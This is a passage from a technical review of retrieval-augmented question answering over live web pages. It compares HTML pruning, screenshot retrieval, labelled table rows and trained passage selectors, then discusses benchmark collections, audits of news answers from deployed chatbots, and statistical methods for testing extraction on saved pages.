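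The last stage uses a language model because a block of a few words gives a vague embedding. Tan and colleagues trained the model on 2,635 examples to write the path to the block that answers the question, as a chain of tags such as `<html><body><table>`. In use it writes nothing. The program reads off the probability that the model gives to each block's path and adds up the logarithms:

score(b) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂) + … + log P(tₙ)

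Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens in the path to block b. Where the tree allows only one continuation, the probability is 1, so the model does not need to run. This saves computation for over 45 per cent of the nodes.

Suppose that on the pool page the model gives the path from `<body>` a probability of 0.02 of leading to the menu, 0.03 to the cookie notice, 0.15 to the heading, 0.35 to the paragraph and 0.45 to the timetable. The scores are the natural logarithms of these probabilities, −3.9, −3.5, −1.9, −1.0 and −0.8. The program deletes the menu first and then the cookie notice. If the page is still too long, it deletes the heading next, which leaves the timetable without the pool's name.

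Tan and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which ranks plain-text chunks with an embedding model and gives the language model the top-ranked 4,000 tokens. The table uses the same measures as before, with exact match for MuSiQue as well. ASQA is a set of ambiguous questions.

| Question set | Llama 8B, chunks | Llama 8B, HtmlRAG | Llama 70B, chunks | Llama 70B, HtmlRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
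| ASQA | 68.5 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 68.5 |
| Natural Questions | 59.0 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | 92.3 | 91.8 | 93.0 | 93.5 |
| HotpotQA | 43.3 | 43.8 | 41.8 | 46.3 |
| MuSiQue | 10.0 | 8.8 | 12.5 | 13.3 |

With the larger reader, HtmlRAG leads by 4.5 points on HotpotQA and by a point or less on the other datasets, which is at most four questions out of 400.

Hua and colleagues found no gain from pruned HTML. In their Wikipedia system, they replaced the reader's third chunk with HtmlRAG's pruned version of the ten best pages, at the same length. Accuracy over 7,851 questions was 70.3 per cent, compared with 70.7 with three chunks. When pruned HTML filled the whole 4,096-token context, accuracy was 28.8 per cent, compared with 71.5 for chunks, and the reader declined to answer 1,305 questions.

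Hua and colleagues explain that HtmlRAG was meant for a handful of search results, and that pruning ten full Wikipedia pages leaves fragments without their headings. Given the pool example, the loss of headings is a plausible explanation. The number of pages is a weaker one, since Tan and colleagues assume 20 pages in their own token counts.

A better explanation for the disagreement is how well each study ranked the chunks it compared with pruned HTML. Tan and colleagues ranked theirs with embeddings or word matching, whereas Hua and colleagues used a proper reranker. Chen and colleagues ran a test that falls between the two, taking most of their questions from Tan and colleagues' own collection and ranking the chunks with a newer embedding model. They scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the reference answer. With a small reader model, HtmlRAG averaged 47.0 and chunks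 averaged 49.4. With Gemma 3 27B, the averages were 51.0 and 50.8. Pruned HTML seems to beat weakly ranked chunks and tie with well-ranked ones.

### Screenshots

PixelRAG, a system by Wang and colleagues, reads web pages as images instead of converting them to text. It takes a screenshot of each page in a browser, removes the menus and sidebars from the image, and cuts the rest into tiles 875 pixels wide and 1,024 pixels tall. English Wikipedia yields about 30 million tiles. An embedding model that accepts images computes a vector for each tile, and the system finds the three tiles whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. It then passes those tiles as images to a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text.

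The recent Qwen models divide an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merge every four patches into one token, so a full tile takes

875 × 1,024 ÷ (16² × 4) = 875 tokens

A text chunk in the same study takes up to 1,024.

Wang and colleagues also trained the embedding model on about 40,000 question-tile pairs, using questions that a language model had written from the tiles. To each pair they added two similar-looking tiles that did not answer the question. Because many facts appear on several pages, a second model first tried to answer the question from each candidate tile, so that tiles containing the answer would not be used as incorrect examples. Training took about three hours on one graphics processor.

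The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Qwen3.5-4B as the reader. MMSearch and Encyclopedic VQA include questions about pictures.

| Question set | No retrieval | Text | Screenshots | Screenshots, trained search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.4 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 58.7 |
| NQ-Tables | 24.5 | 42.5 | 47.0 | 48.8 |
| SimpleQA | 7.0 | 71.6 | 73.8 | 78.8 |
| MMSearch | 12.7 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
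| Encyclopedic VQA | 27.2 | 29.6 | 40.7 | 45.1 |
| LiveVQA (news) | 63.6 | 59.0 | 70.3 | 70.0 |

On the news questions, the reader did worse with retrieved text than with no text. This is one of the few results from outside Wikipedia, and it draws on 668,000 articles from the BBC, AP News and CNN. We can infer little from it about ordinary questions on news pages, because each question comes with a press photograph and five possible answers, and the search has to match the photograph as well as the words. Text search found the right article for 16.2 per cent of the questions and screenshot search for 38.9 per cent, so the text reader was usually working from the wrong articles.

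Two further conditions separate the effect of search from the effect of reading. When the system searched screenshots but used character recognition to convert the tiles it found to text, it scored 64.5 on news, so about half of the 11-point gap came from better search and half from reading the pictures. The same condition scored 72.2 on SimpleQA, between text at 71.6 and screenshots at 73.8. When the system searched text and then drew the chunks as images, it scored 67.4 on SimpleQA, lower than with plain text, so turning text into a picture did not help once the original layout was gone.

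Screenshots also need a capable model. On SimpleQA, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 62.8 with screenshots and 66.3 with text, but from Qwen3-VL-4B onwards, every model that Wang and colleagues tested did at least as well with screenshots as with text. Qwen3.5-27B scored 75.9 with screenshots and 71.1 with text. The number of tokens also depends on the model. For Qwen3.5 models, three screenshot tiles took about 2,620 tokens, close to the 2,390 for three text chunks. For Llama 4 Maverick, the tiles took 5,613 tokens and the text chunks 2,175.

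Shrinking the screenshot tiles saves tokens but can lower accuracy. Halving the pixels cut a reader model's accuracy on 500 held-out questions from 90.5 to 85.4 per cent without extra training, and training on shrunken tiles raised it to 94.7 per cent. The questions were synthetic, like the training data, so the gain may be smaller on real ones. When a GPT-5 agent answered questions that need many Wikipedia pages, a screenshot-based search tool gave the best score and cost a quarter to half as much as the alternatives, partly because the agent searched less.

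On Wikipedia, most of this advantage over text disappears when both systems have a reranker. Hua and colleagues built their own text index, which combines embeddings with word matching. With a reranker, it outscored the reranked screenshots on all three question sets, by 64.8 to 62.3 per cent on Natural Questions, 48.4 to 47.4 on NQ-Tables and 83.6 to 82.7 on SimpleQA. Screenshots are still the better choice when the question or the answer involves a picture.

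Screenshots also have practical drawbacks. The Wikipedia tiles take up 5.6 terabytes, although a system can delete them and redraw pages from saved files when needed. The reader can't follow links in a picture, and a program can't easily check a picture for an exact name or number. Wang and colleagues' method also includes some cleaning, since their program removes menus from the picture before cutting it into tiles. A screenshot of a council's live page might show a cookie notice on top of the timetable.

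### Rebuilt table rows

Search usually finds the right page but returns the wrong part of it. Tessera, a system by Hua and colleagues, therefore uses the ranked chunks to choose which pages to reopen. It then extracts single table rows, paragraphs and list items from those pages' HTML, each with the labels that explain it.

Suppose the pool's timetable had merged cells, as many do:

```html
<h2>Opening hours</h2>
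<table>
  <caption>Summer timetable</caption>
  <tr><th rowspan="2">Day</th><th colspan="2">Main pool</th>
      <th rowspan="2">Booking</th></tr>
  <tr><th>Opens</th><th>Closes</th></tr>
  <tr><td>Saturday</td><td>08:00</td><td>18:00</td>
      <td rowspan="2">Not needed</td></tr>
  <tr><td>Sunday</td><td>09:00</td><td>16:00</td></tr>
</table>
```

A simple converter pairs each cell with the first header row in order. For Saturday this gives "Day: Saturday, Main pool: 08:00, Booking: 18:00", with no label for "Not needed". Tessera works as follows:

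1. It collects the distinct pages behind the ten best chunks and loads their saved HTML.
2. It copies every merged cell into all the positions it covers, so that each row has one cell per column:

| Day | Main pool | Main pool | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Opens | Closes | Booking |
| Saturday | 08:00 | 18:00 | Not needed |
| Sunday | 09:00 | 16:00 | Not needed |

3. It joins the header cells in each column from top to bottom and adds the page title, the section and the caption. The Saturday row becomes `Marlow Road Pool > Opening hours > Summer timetable - Day: Saturday | Main pool > Opens: 08:00 | Main pool > Closes: 18:00 | Booking: Not needed`. Paragraphs, list items and captions get their page title and section in the same way. A Wikipedia page gives about 150 such units.
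4. It keeps the 100 units that share the most words with the question, out of roughly a thousand. The bare Saturday row shares only "Saturday", but the completed one also shares "Marlow", "Road" and "Pool". The reranker then scores the 100.
5. It packs the best units into the space of the third chunk, which it removes. Rows from one table go together under a single copy of their labels, so about 14 lines fit instead of 11.

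For the pool question, the block should contain both the Saturday row and the paragraph with the last-entry rule, even if they were far apart on the page.

Accuracy over the 7,851 questions rose from 70.7 to 75.7 per cent, with 620 answers gained and 225 lost. The gain was 3.2 points on Natural Questions, 4.4 on NQ-Tables and 7.0 on SimpleQA. Tessera gained 5.6 points when added to screenshots, with a block of text replacing the third tile. Most of the losses are inherent in the method, because the chunk it removes sometimes contains the answer.

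The gain depends on where the evidence is. Questions with evidence only in tables or infoboxes gained 13.8 points, compared with 2.4 for questions with evidence only in prose. A site of articles would therefore benefit much less than a site of timetables.

To see which part of the method mattered, Hua and colleagues changed what went into the third slot:

| Third slot | Accuracy (%) | NQ-Tables only (%) |
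|---|---|---|
| Third chunk | 70.8 | 48.4 |
| Chunks with the page title added | 71.3 | 48.0 |
| Rows and paragraphs without labels | 72.6 | 48.3 |
| Rows and paragraphs with labels | 75.4 | 51.7 |

Choosing smaller pieces raised the score by 1.8 points, and labelling them added another 2.9. On NQ-Tables, small pieces without labels did not help. Pairing cells with the first header row mislabels a third of Wikipedia's table rows, but correcting this by resolving merged cells raised the NQ-Tables score by only 1.4 points and the overall score by 0.2. The model can probably often infer the right label from the value.

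Filling the entire context with units scored 74.1 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent for two chunks and a block of units, because rows and list items don't replace running prose. A 3,000-token context, half of it units, scored 76.1 per cent, while 12,000 tokens of ordinary chunks scored 73.2 per cent, so adding more text didn't make up for using worse pieces.

Hua and colleagues tested other ways to fill the same slot, which makes this the best controlled comparison of forms available:

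| Context of about 3,000 tokens | Accuracy (%) | Extra processing |
|---|---|---|
| Three screenshot tiles | 69.6 | Drawing and indexing tiles in advance |
| Two chunks and pruned HTML (HtmlRAG) | 70.3 | 68 GPU-seconds per question |
| Three text chunks | 70.7 | None |
| Two chunks and model-written summaries | 71.9 | 1 GPU-second per page |
| Two chunks and rows from Docling | 75.0 | 7.9 seconds per page |
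| Two chunks and Tessera's units | 75.7 | 0.015 seconds per page, plus 0.2 GPU-seconds per question |

Docling, a free document converter, also writes out table rows with their headers, and it scored within a point of Tessera, so labelling the rows accounts for most of the gain. But in an agent that searches several times per question, Docling's rows lowered accuracy from 44.5 to 43.6 per cent, while Tessera raised it to 47.5. On FRAMES, whose questions need several pages, Tessera raised accuracy from 59.2 to 64.4 per cent.

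All of these results come from Wikipedia, where tables nearly always hold data. Many other sites use tables to arrange the page, and Tessera would turn those into text with meaningless labels. It also cannot recover a page that the search missed. It closed just over half of the gap to Hua and colleagues' oracle test, and most of the remaining gap came from pages outside the ten retrieved.

### Passages selected for the question

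Tessera chooses units with a general reranker, whereas Chen and colleagues trained a model, IndexLM, to choose parts of a page directly. A program cleans the HTML, splits it into blocks at its tags and numbers them. It searches the scripts for text before deleting them, because some sites keep their content there. The model reads the question, the page title and the numbered blocks, and writes only the numbers of the relevant ones. If the pool's heading, paragraph and timetable were blocks 8 to 10, the right output would be `[[8,10]]`. On a page with nothing relevant, it writes `NA`. The program then copies the chosen blocks and converts them to Markdown.

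IndexLM resembles the block-labelling extractor that Liu and colleagues built, except that it takes the question into account. In both systems, the model can't invent text, and its short output makes it fast. When asked to find a page's main content, IndexLM's largest version wrote 25 tokens on average, compared with 1,570 for a model of the same size that wrote out the content.

For training, Chen and colleagues took 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, collected pages for them with Google Search, and added part of MultiHopRAG, a set of questions about news articles. They had a large model, DeepSeek V3.1, mark the relevant blocks on each page five times, and kept the blocks it marked in at least three runs. They trained versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

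The test covered 1,754 questions, most with 20 to 35 web pages each, and a limit of 4,096 tokens of context. Scores are average F1 over five question sets:

| What the reader received | Tokens per question | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned HTML, cut at the limit | 4,096 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Markdown, cut at the limit | 4,096 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| HtmlRAG | 3,562 | 47.0 | 51.0 |
| Best-ranked Markdown chunks | 4,094 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
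| Text written out by an untrained 4B model | 2,563 | 51.7 | 54.2 |
| Firecrawl Extract | 1,319 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| IndexLM, 0.6 billion | 1,966 | 54.7 | 57.6 |
| IndexLM, 4 billion | 1,928 | 55.4 | 57.9 |

IndexLM scored 6 to 7 points higher than chunks while using half as many tokens. When Chen and colleagues raised the token limit for chunks, their score improved until it peaked at 12,000 tokens, but it was still lower than IndexLM's score at 512 tokens.

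In Chen and colleagues' tests with the small reader, Firecrawl Extract scored 45.4 on HotpotQA and the largest IndexLM scored 41.6. This contradicts their claim that IndexLM matches or beats the other methods on every question set. The comparison is uncertain because they ran Firecrawl on only a tenth of the questions to save money. The Firecrawl score is also their own measurement, not the company's.

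IndexLM's lead over chunks may be smaller in a well-built system. The chunk method ranked passages with a small embedding model and no reranker, and a reranker added 9 to 12 points to a text system on Wikipedia. IndexLM was also trained on other questions from three of the five test sets, but its lead was similar or larger on TriviaQA, which was not in its training data.

IndexLM discards a lot of evidence. Chen and colleagues also tested it on pages where earlier annotators had marked the sentences that support the answer. The largest version kept only 39.6 per cent of that text, while chunk ranking kept 83.8 per cent, along with much irrelevant text. IndexLM can still do well when 30 pages repeat the same facts, because another page often supplies what it dropped, but no other page repeats the facts on the council's pool page.

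### Pages turned into facts

A model can also read a page as a list of triples, each with a subject, a property and a value, such as `(Marlow Road Pool, Saturday closing time, 18:00)`. Search engines have long used such triples. Sun and colleagues asked whether these triples still help a language model that can read the page itself.

People wrote out every triple on each test page, and the models received these along with the page's text. On complete pages, the triples raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 75.9 to 83.8 per cent and GPT-4o's from 86.3 to 90.5. On pages without menus and advertisements, the 70B model had little to gain because it already scored 94.7, but the 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 72.6 to 85.1.

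No live system has perfect triples, and models extract them badly. The best extraction F1 was 77 per cent on the cleaned pages and 28 per cent on complete ones. The second figure is low partly because the researchers first shortened the complete pages with Trafilatura, which removed much of the data. When they gave a trained 70B model the triples that a model of the same size had extracted from complete pages, accuracy rose by about a point in one version and fell by about a point in another.

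Training the model to extract triples was more useful than giving it extracted triples. After training on both question answering and extraction, the 70B model scored 83.5 per cent on complete pages with no triples in its input, about the same as the untrained model with perfect triples. Training on question answering alone gave 83.2 per cent, so the extraction task added almost nothing for the large model. Adding the extraction task raised the 3B model's score from 66.5 to 72.6 per cent.

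For sites with many pages in one layout, a faster method is to extract the data with a small program. Sun and colleagues had a language model write one for each website from two example pages. Each program runs in about 1/3,000 of the time a small language model needs. On the cleaned pages, adding the extracted triples raised the 3B model's score from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent but lowered the 70B model's from 94.7 to 92.9, because wrong triples distract a model that could already read the table. If all the council's pool pages share one template, one program could cover them, but a redesign of the site would break it.

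### What ten live pages cost

The table estimates the tokens and time each form takes for ten pages, based on figures from these studies. The studies used different pages and processors, so only the large differences between forms are reliable.

| Form | Tokens for the reader | Work after fetching |
|---|---|---|
| Raw HTML | 800,000 to 1,100,000 | None |
| Cleaned HTML, whole pages | 40,000 to 70,000 | Fixed rules, almost free |
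| Screenshots, whole pages | About 37,000 | Loading each page in a browser |
| Pruned HTML | 4,000 | Seconds to minutes of GPU time |
| IndexLM, 0.6 billion | Up to 2,000 | About 14 seconds of GPU time |
| Two chunks and Tessera's units | 3,000 | Under half a second, plus ranking the chunks |

The figure for raw HTML is based on average page sizes, and ten pages of median size would take only about 230,000 tokens. Screenshots of whole pages take about as many tokens as cleaned HTML. A Wikipedia article fills 4.2 tiles on average, or about 3,700 tokens. The estimate for pruned HTML is vague because the sources conflict. Tan and colleagues report about 37 milliseconds for both pruning stages, Hua and colleagues 68 GPU-seconds for ten Wikipedia pages, and Chen and colleagues 14.6 seconds for a single page. The 37-millisecond figure may cover only part of the work.

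IndexLM took 1.39 seconds a page. A system can spread the pages over several processors, which shortens the wait but doesn't lower the total cost. Running a second model over every page can cost more than it saves in tokens if the reader is small and cheap, but with an expensive reader, cutting 40,000 tokens to 2,000 can save many times what the selection costs.

For most builders, the easiest improvement is to save the HTML and rebuild the table rows with their labels, which needs no new model. On sites that are mainly prose, well-ranked chunks of plain text do nearly as well. Screenshots and trained selectors take more work to set up, so a builder should first check on a sample of real questions that these methods can fix whatever is making the model miss the answers.

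## Testing under the conditions of deployment

Most public benchmarks use text that was cleaned years ago and never changes, so a system can score well on them and still answer badly from live pages. A benchmark can also underestimate a system when its collection lacks the evidence needed to answer its questions.

### The 2018 Wikipedia passages

Many studies of question answering search the same copy of Wikipedia, which was made for DPR, an early embedding search system. It contains the prose of the English Wikipedia of 20 December 2018, cut into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each, with the tables, infoboxes, lists and disambiguation pages deleted (Xiong and Zhang, *SimpleWikiSearch*, 2026).

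Most of the losses in a live system cannot happen with this 2018 collection. No fetch can fail, and the extractor has no menus to remove. The collection also has no tables, which, together with captions, accounted for most of the extraction losses in Hua and colleagues' trace. If Marlow Road Pool had a Wikipedia article, the collection would keep the sentence about last entry and drop the timetable. A test that uses only questions the passages can answer therefore leaves out the questions that models answer worst from live pages.

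The short passages suited the models of the time, which could read little text at once. Xiong and Zhang argue that such passages are a poor default for a model that can search repeatedly and open whole articles. Their replacement uses the Wikipedia of June 2026, with 7,189,602 articles in about 10.8 million chunks. It keeps section headings and tables, and its chunks are up to fifteen times as long. It starts from wikitext, as mwparserfromhell did in the comparison of extractors, so it may still lose part of the infoboxes. Xiong and Zhang did not run the same model on the old passages, so their results don't show how much the old format changes a score.

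They also list details that papers on search agents often leave out, such as which copy of Wikipedia the agents searched, how the researchers cleaned and divided the pages, and how they formatted and shortened the search results. The number of rounds an agent may take can matter too. With a cap of 20 rounds, the small model Qwen3.5-4B submitted an answer to 96 per cent of the simple questions in PopQA but only 66 per cent of those in FRAMES, which need several pages. A deployed system with a tighter cap could score much lower on FRAMES with the same model and text.

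### A collection that lacks the evidence

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked whether the 2018 passages contain the evidence needed to answer the multi-step questions in three popular datasets, HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. In these datasets, each answer is labelled with its supporting documents, and 295,331 of those documents were missing from the collection. Of the 9,000 questions the researchers used to train search agents, 3,321 (37 per cent) had supporting evidence that no search of the collection could find.

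The researchers added the missing documents and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each version of the collection, using four algorithms that differ mainly in how they reward individual searches. They then tested every agent on both versions. The table gives the average exact-match score over five question sets:

| Algorithm | Trained on 2018, tested on 2018 | Trained on 2018, tested on repaired | Trained on repaired, tested on 2018 | Trained on repaired, tested on repaired |
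|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 36.2 | 43.7 | 39.9 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 36.9 | 44.1 | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 36.4 | 43.7 | 40.5 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 35.8 | 42.6 | 35.6 | 44.6 |

An agent trained on the repaired collection scored 8.6 to 9.6 points lower when it searched the 2018 collection instead. The gap between the best and worst algorithms also shrank, from 4.9 points on the repaired collection to 1.1 on the 2018 one, and Search-R1 fell from first place to third.

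Zhao and colleagues conclude that repairing the collection matters more than choosing the algorithm. That holds for the full repair, which added 8.9 to 13.3 points. But repairing only the training collection added 2.1 to 5.8 points, about as much as the choice of algorithm did.

Missing evidence also misdirects the training. The model attempts each question eight times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest. With Search-R1, the model got 1,697 of the 3,321 unsupported questions right at least once, probably from memory in most cases. On 866 of those, only some attempts succeeded, so the algorithm reinforced searches that had probably found nothing useful. When the researchers removed all the unsupported questions from training, agents trained on the two collections scored within about a point of each other.

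The repaired scores are probably a little too high, because every document the researchers added is one that some question needs, while a complete Wikipedia would also add competing pages. The gain is concentrated where they added the documents. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the score of the Search-R1 agent trained on the repaired collection rose from 46.0 to 70.6 when it could search that collection. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions whose documents they did not add, its score fell from 49.0 to 47.0.

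The missing documents may also help explain why Liang and colleagues' model did no better with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia than with Google snippets. Their copy probably has the same gaps, and if so, the test understated what a good curated source can do.

### Fixed collections and the live web

BrowseComp is a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) compare its three current versions in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*. They built the Wikipedia version, so they have a stake in the comparison.

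| Version | What the system searches | Realism | Repeatability | Control over the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | The live web | High, with real search engines and page failures | Low, because pages and rankings change | Low |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100,195 documents, for 830 questions | Low, with few competing pages | High | High |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 25,587,229 Wikipedia documents, for 232 questions | Medium, with many competing pages from one site | High | High, with the right pages marked |

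The size of the collection matters because each added document can outrank the right one, as in the test on a fictional company's documents. A system tuned on 100,000 documents may therefore score higher in testing than it would on the web. BrowseComp-Wikipedia is closer to the web in size, but it keeps only the questions that can be answered from Wikipedia alone. Its documents also can't all be separate articles, since English Wikipedia has only about 7.2 million.

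Another problem with live tests is that well-known questions spread across the web together with their answers, as happened with the questions in Lyu and colleagues' comparison with Google.

Comparing a fixed collection fairly with a live search engine is also difficult. Yang, Han and colleagues let agents browse Wikipedia through the search service Perplexity for up to 100 turns, and counted the pages in the order the searches returned them. They prompted their own system, which searched the fixed collection, to rank its pages at the end. That gives their system an advantage for the top-ranked page, where it led by 9.7 to 2.6 per cent with Claude 4.6 Opus. Over the first 100 pages, where order matters less, it led by only 36.1 to 32.3 per cent, and with GPT-5.4 it trailed by 18.5 to 31.5.

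In *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?*, Chen, Alrashed and colleagues at Google (2026) had agents look for datasets in live Google indexes, because they considered fixed collections too clean and too likely to be out of date. They saved the text of each returned page at the time of the query, and the grading model scored the saved copy. *Needle in the Web* instead retrieves the page again to grade an answer, so a right answer can be marked wrong if the page has changed or blocks the second request.

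In the Google test of 58 queries, an agent that searched the general web answered 40 per cent more queries than one limited to 90 million dataset records with machine-readable descriptions, but the limited agent's precision was 65.7 per cent higher. The Icelandic service found a similar trade-off between coverage and source quality.

### Audits of deployed assistants

Another way to test under real conditions is to ask public chatbots questions and have experts grade the answers. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, put 30 news questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of four assistants in May and June 2025. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

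The journalists found a significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers, and some issue in 81 per cent. The table gives the percentage of answers with a significant issue:

| Assistant | Any kind | Sourcing |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| All | 45 | 31 |

Sourcing issues include claims that the cited page does not support, invented links and answers with no source. They appear in about two thirds of the answers that had a significant issue of any kind (31 of 45). Gemini accounts for much of this. Across the other three assistants, about 34 per cent of answers had a significant issue and 18 per cent had a significant sourcing issue.

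Gemini often credited a broadcaster by name but linked to another site or to nothing. The researchers suspect that their prompt encouraged this, because each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". If so, part of the headline figure reflects how Gemini responded to that request and has little to do with the pages.

Accuracy differed much less between assistants, with significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 per cent of each one's answers. Outdated information was among the most common causes. The assistants did worst on changing stories. 47 per cent of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 per cent for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

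The BBC ran an earlier round on its own, and its share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 per cent in that round to 37 per cent in the later one. The questions changed between rounds, and the BBC moved from paid to free versions of some products, so the drop is only a rough measure of progress. The models behind the 2025 answers, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also much less capable than today's.

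The EBU wrote in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 figures and reported that 10 per cent of people in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey used AI chatbots for news.

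*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer audit by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff scored the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented old information as current, or gave the rules of one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to all of it. Some also changed their answers over time, which someone who asked each question only once would miss.

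Neither audit can separate the effect of page quality from other causes. The EBU and the BBC didn't test the same assistants without search or with curated text, and they couldn't see what text reached each model. Two of their examples show why this matters:

- Copilot claimed that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The page was out of date, so cleaner text would not have helped.
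- Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility months after it had happened, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. The model may have misread the page, or an earlier step may have dropped the relevant sentence before the model received it.

Broadcasters that normally block AI assistants lifted the blocks for the test, so the results leave out fetch failures that ordinary users would meet. The researchers also chose questions that most of the broadcasters had covered, which made good sources easier to find. The assistants could therefore do worse in ordinary use than the audit suggests, although asking them for particular sources may have made the sourcing figures look too bad.

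### A test on frozen pages

A builder can keep the realism of live pages and still repeat the test by saving the pages once and running every comparison on the saved copies:

1. Collect questions that real users ask, including some that the web pages won't answer. New questions are less likely to have their answers posted online.
2. Run the search once for each question. Save the list of addresses and the HTML exactly as the program received it, with the date.
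3. Open the same pages in a browser on the same day. Write down the correct answer and mark the passage that supports it.
4. Give the model each question under the four conditions below, with the same prompt and settings.
5. Grade each reply as right, wrong or declined.

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | The question alone |
| Raw page | The saved HTML, cut at a fixed number of tokens |
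| Extracted text | The extractor's output for the same pages, in the same order and with the same limit |
| Gold passage | The supporting passage from the browser copy, with its headings and labels |

The difference in accuracy between raw pages and extracted text shows how much cleaning helps. The difference between extracted text and gold passages shows the combined effect of the remaining problems, including failed fetches, dropped tables and distracting text. If many answers are still wrong with gold passages, either the model is misreading the text or the reference answers are faulty. If the model does better with no retrieval than with extracted text, the builder should first work out when the system ought to search.

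Raw pages often exceed the limit, so the test should record whether the supporting words remained after truncation. Otherwise a builder can't tell whether the tags confused the model or pushed the evidence past the limit, which was the problem with Tan and colleagues' comparison of formats. A fifth condition, using the chunks the deployed system would select, shows whether ranking recovers answers or loses more.

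Freezing the pages also limits the test to failures present on the day of saving. A site may block the program a month later, or move its timetable into a script. Repeating the procedure with fresh pages every month or two captures such changes, and each round needs new reference answers because the facts may have changed too.

Word overlap with the reference answer is a poor way to grade the replies. On 300 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, Xiong and Zhang found that GPT-5.4 had an overlap score of 67.9 and the small Qwen3.5-9B had 82.3. A language model that judged whether the answers were factually correct rated the two almost equally, at 90.3 and 89.7 per cent. The larger model probably wrote longer answers or phrased them differently. The format of a page can also change the length of a reply, so overlap scores could differ between formats even when the answers are equally correct. A language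 model is a better judge, provided that people check a sample of its grades.

### Counting changed answers

Because every condition uses the same questions, a builder can compare the results question by question. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions the model answers 700 correctly with extracted text and 675 with raw pages. The difference of 25 comes from 65 questions that the model answered correctly only with extracted text and 40 that it answered correctly only with raw pages. The other 895 had the same outcome either way, so they don't show which condition is better.

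If the two conditions were equally good, the 105 changed answers would split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

z = (lost − gained) ÷ √(lost + gained) = (65 − 40) ÷ √105 ≈ 2.4

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.5 per cent of the time, so the 2.5-point drop is probably real. Its 95 per cent range is wide, from about 0.5 to 4.5 points. If the builder had treated the two runs as separate samples of 1,000 questions, z would have been only 1.2, and the same drop would have looked like noise.

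Detecting a one-point drop at the usual threshold (z of about 2) takes some 4,000 questions if about a tenth of the answers change, as they do here. Many of the one- or two-point gaps in published comparisons were measured on only a few hundred.

Accuracy alone would also hide the larger change in this example. Suppose that the replies divide like this:

| With extracted text | Raw page: right | Raw page: wrong | Raw page: declined | Total |
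|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 635 | 50 | 15 | 700 |
| Wrong | 10 | 100 | 10 | 120 |
| Declined | 30 | 45 | 105 | 180 |
| Total | 675 | 195 | 130 | 1,000 |

With raw pages, right answers fall by 25, but wrong answers rise by 75, from 120 to 195. Since 95 answers become wrong and 20 stop being wrong, z is 75 ÷ √115, or about 7. CRAG's truthfulness score (right minus wrong) falls from 58 to 48.

Running several comparisons can make these calculations look more certain than they are. Four conditions allow six comparisons, and if a builder runs all of them, the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is roughly one in four. It is safer to decide in advance which comparison matters.

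Questions about the same site also tend to fail together. If 50 of the 1,000 questions are about council pools and the extractor drops the timetable from their shared template, that one fault could make the model miss most of the 50. The formula counts them as separate pieces of evidence. To allow for this, the builder can draw whole sites at random from the test set, with repeats, and recalculate the difference, then do this several thousand times to see how much the difference varies.
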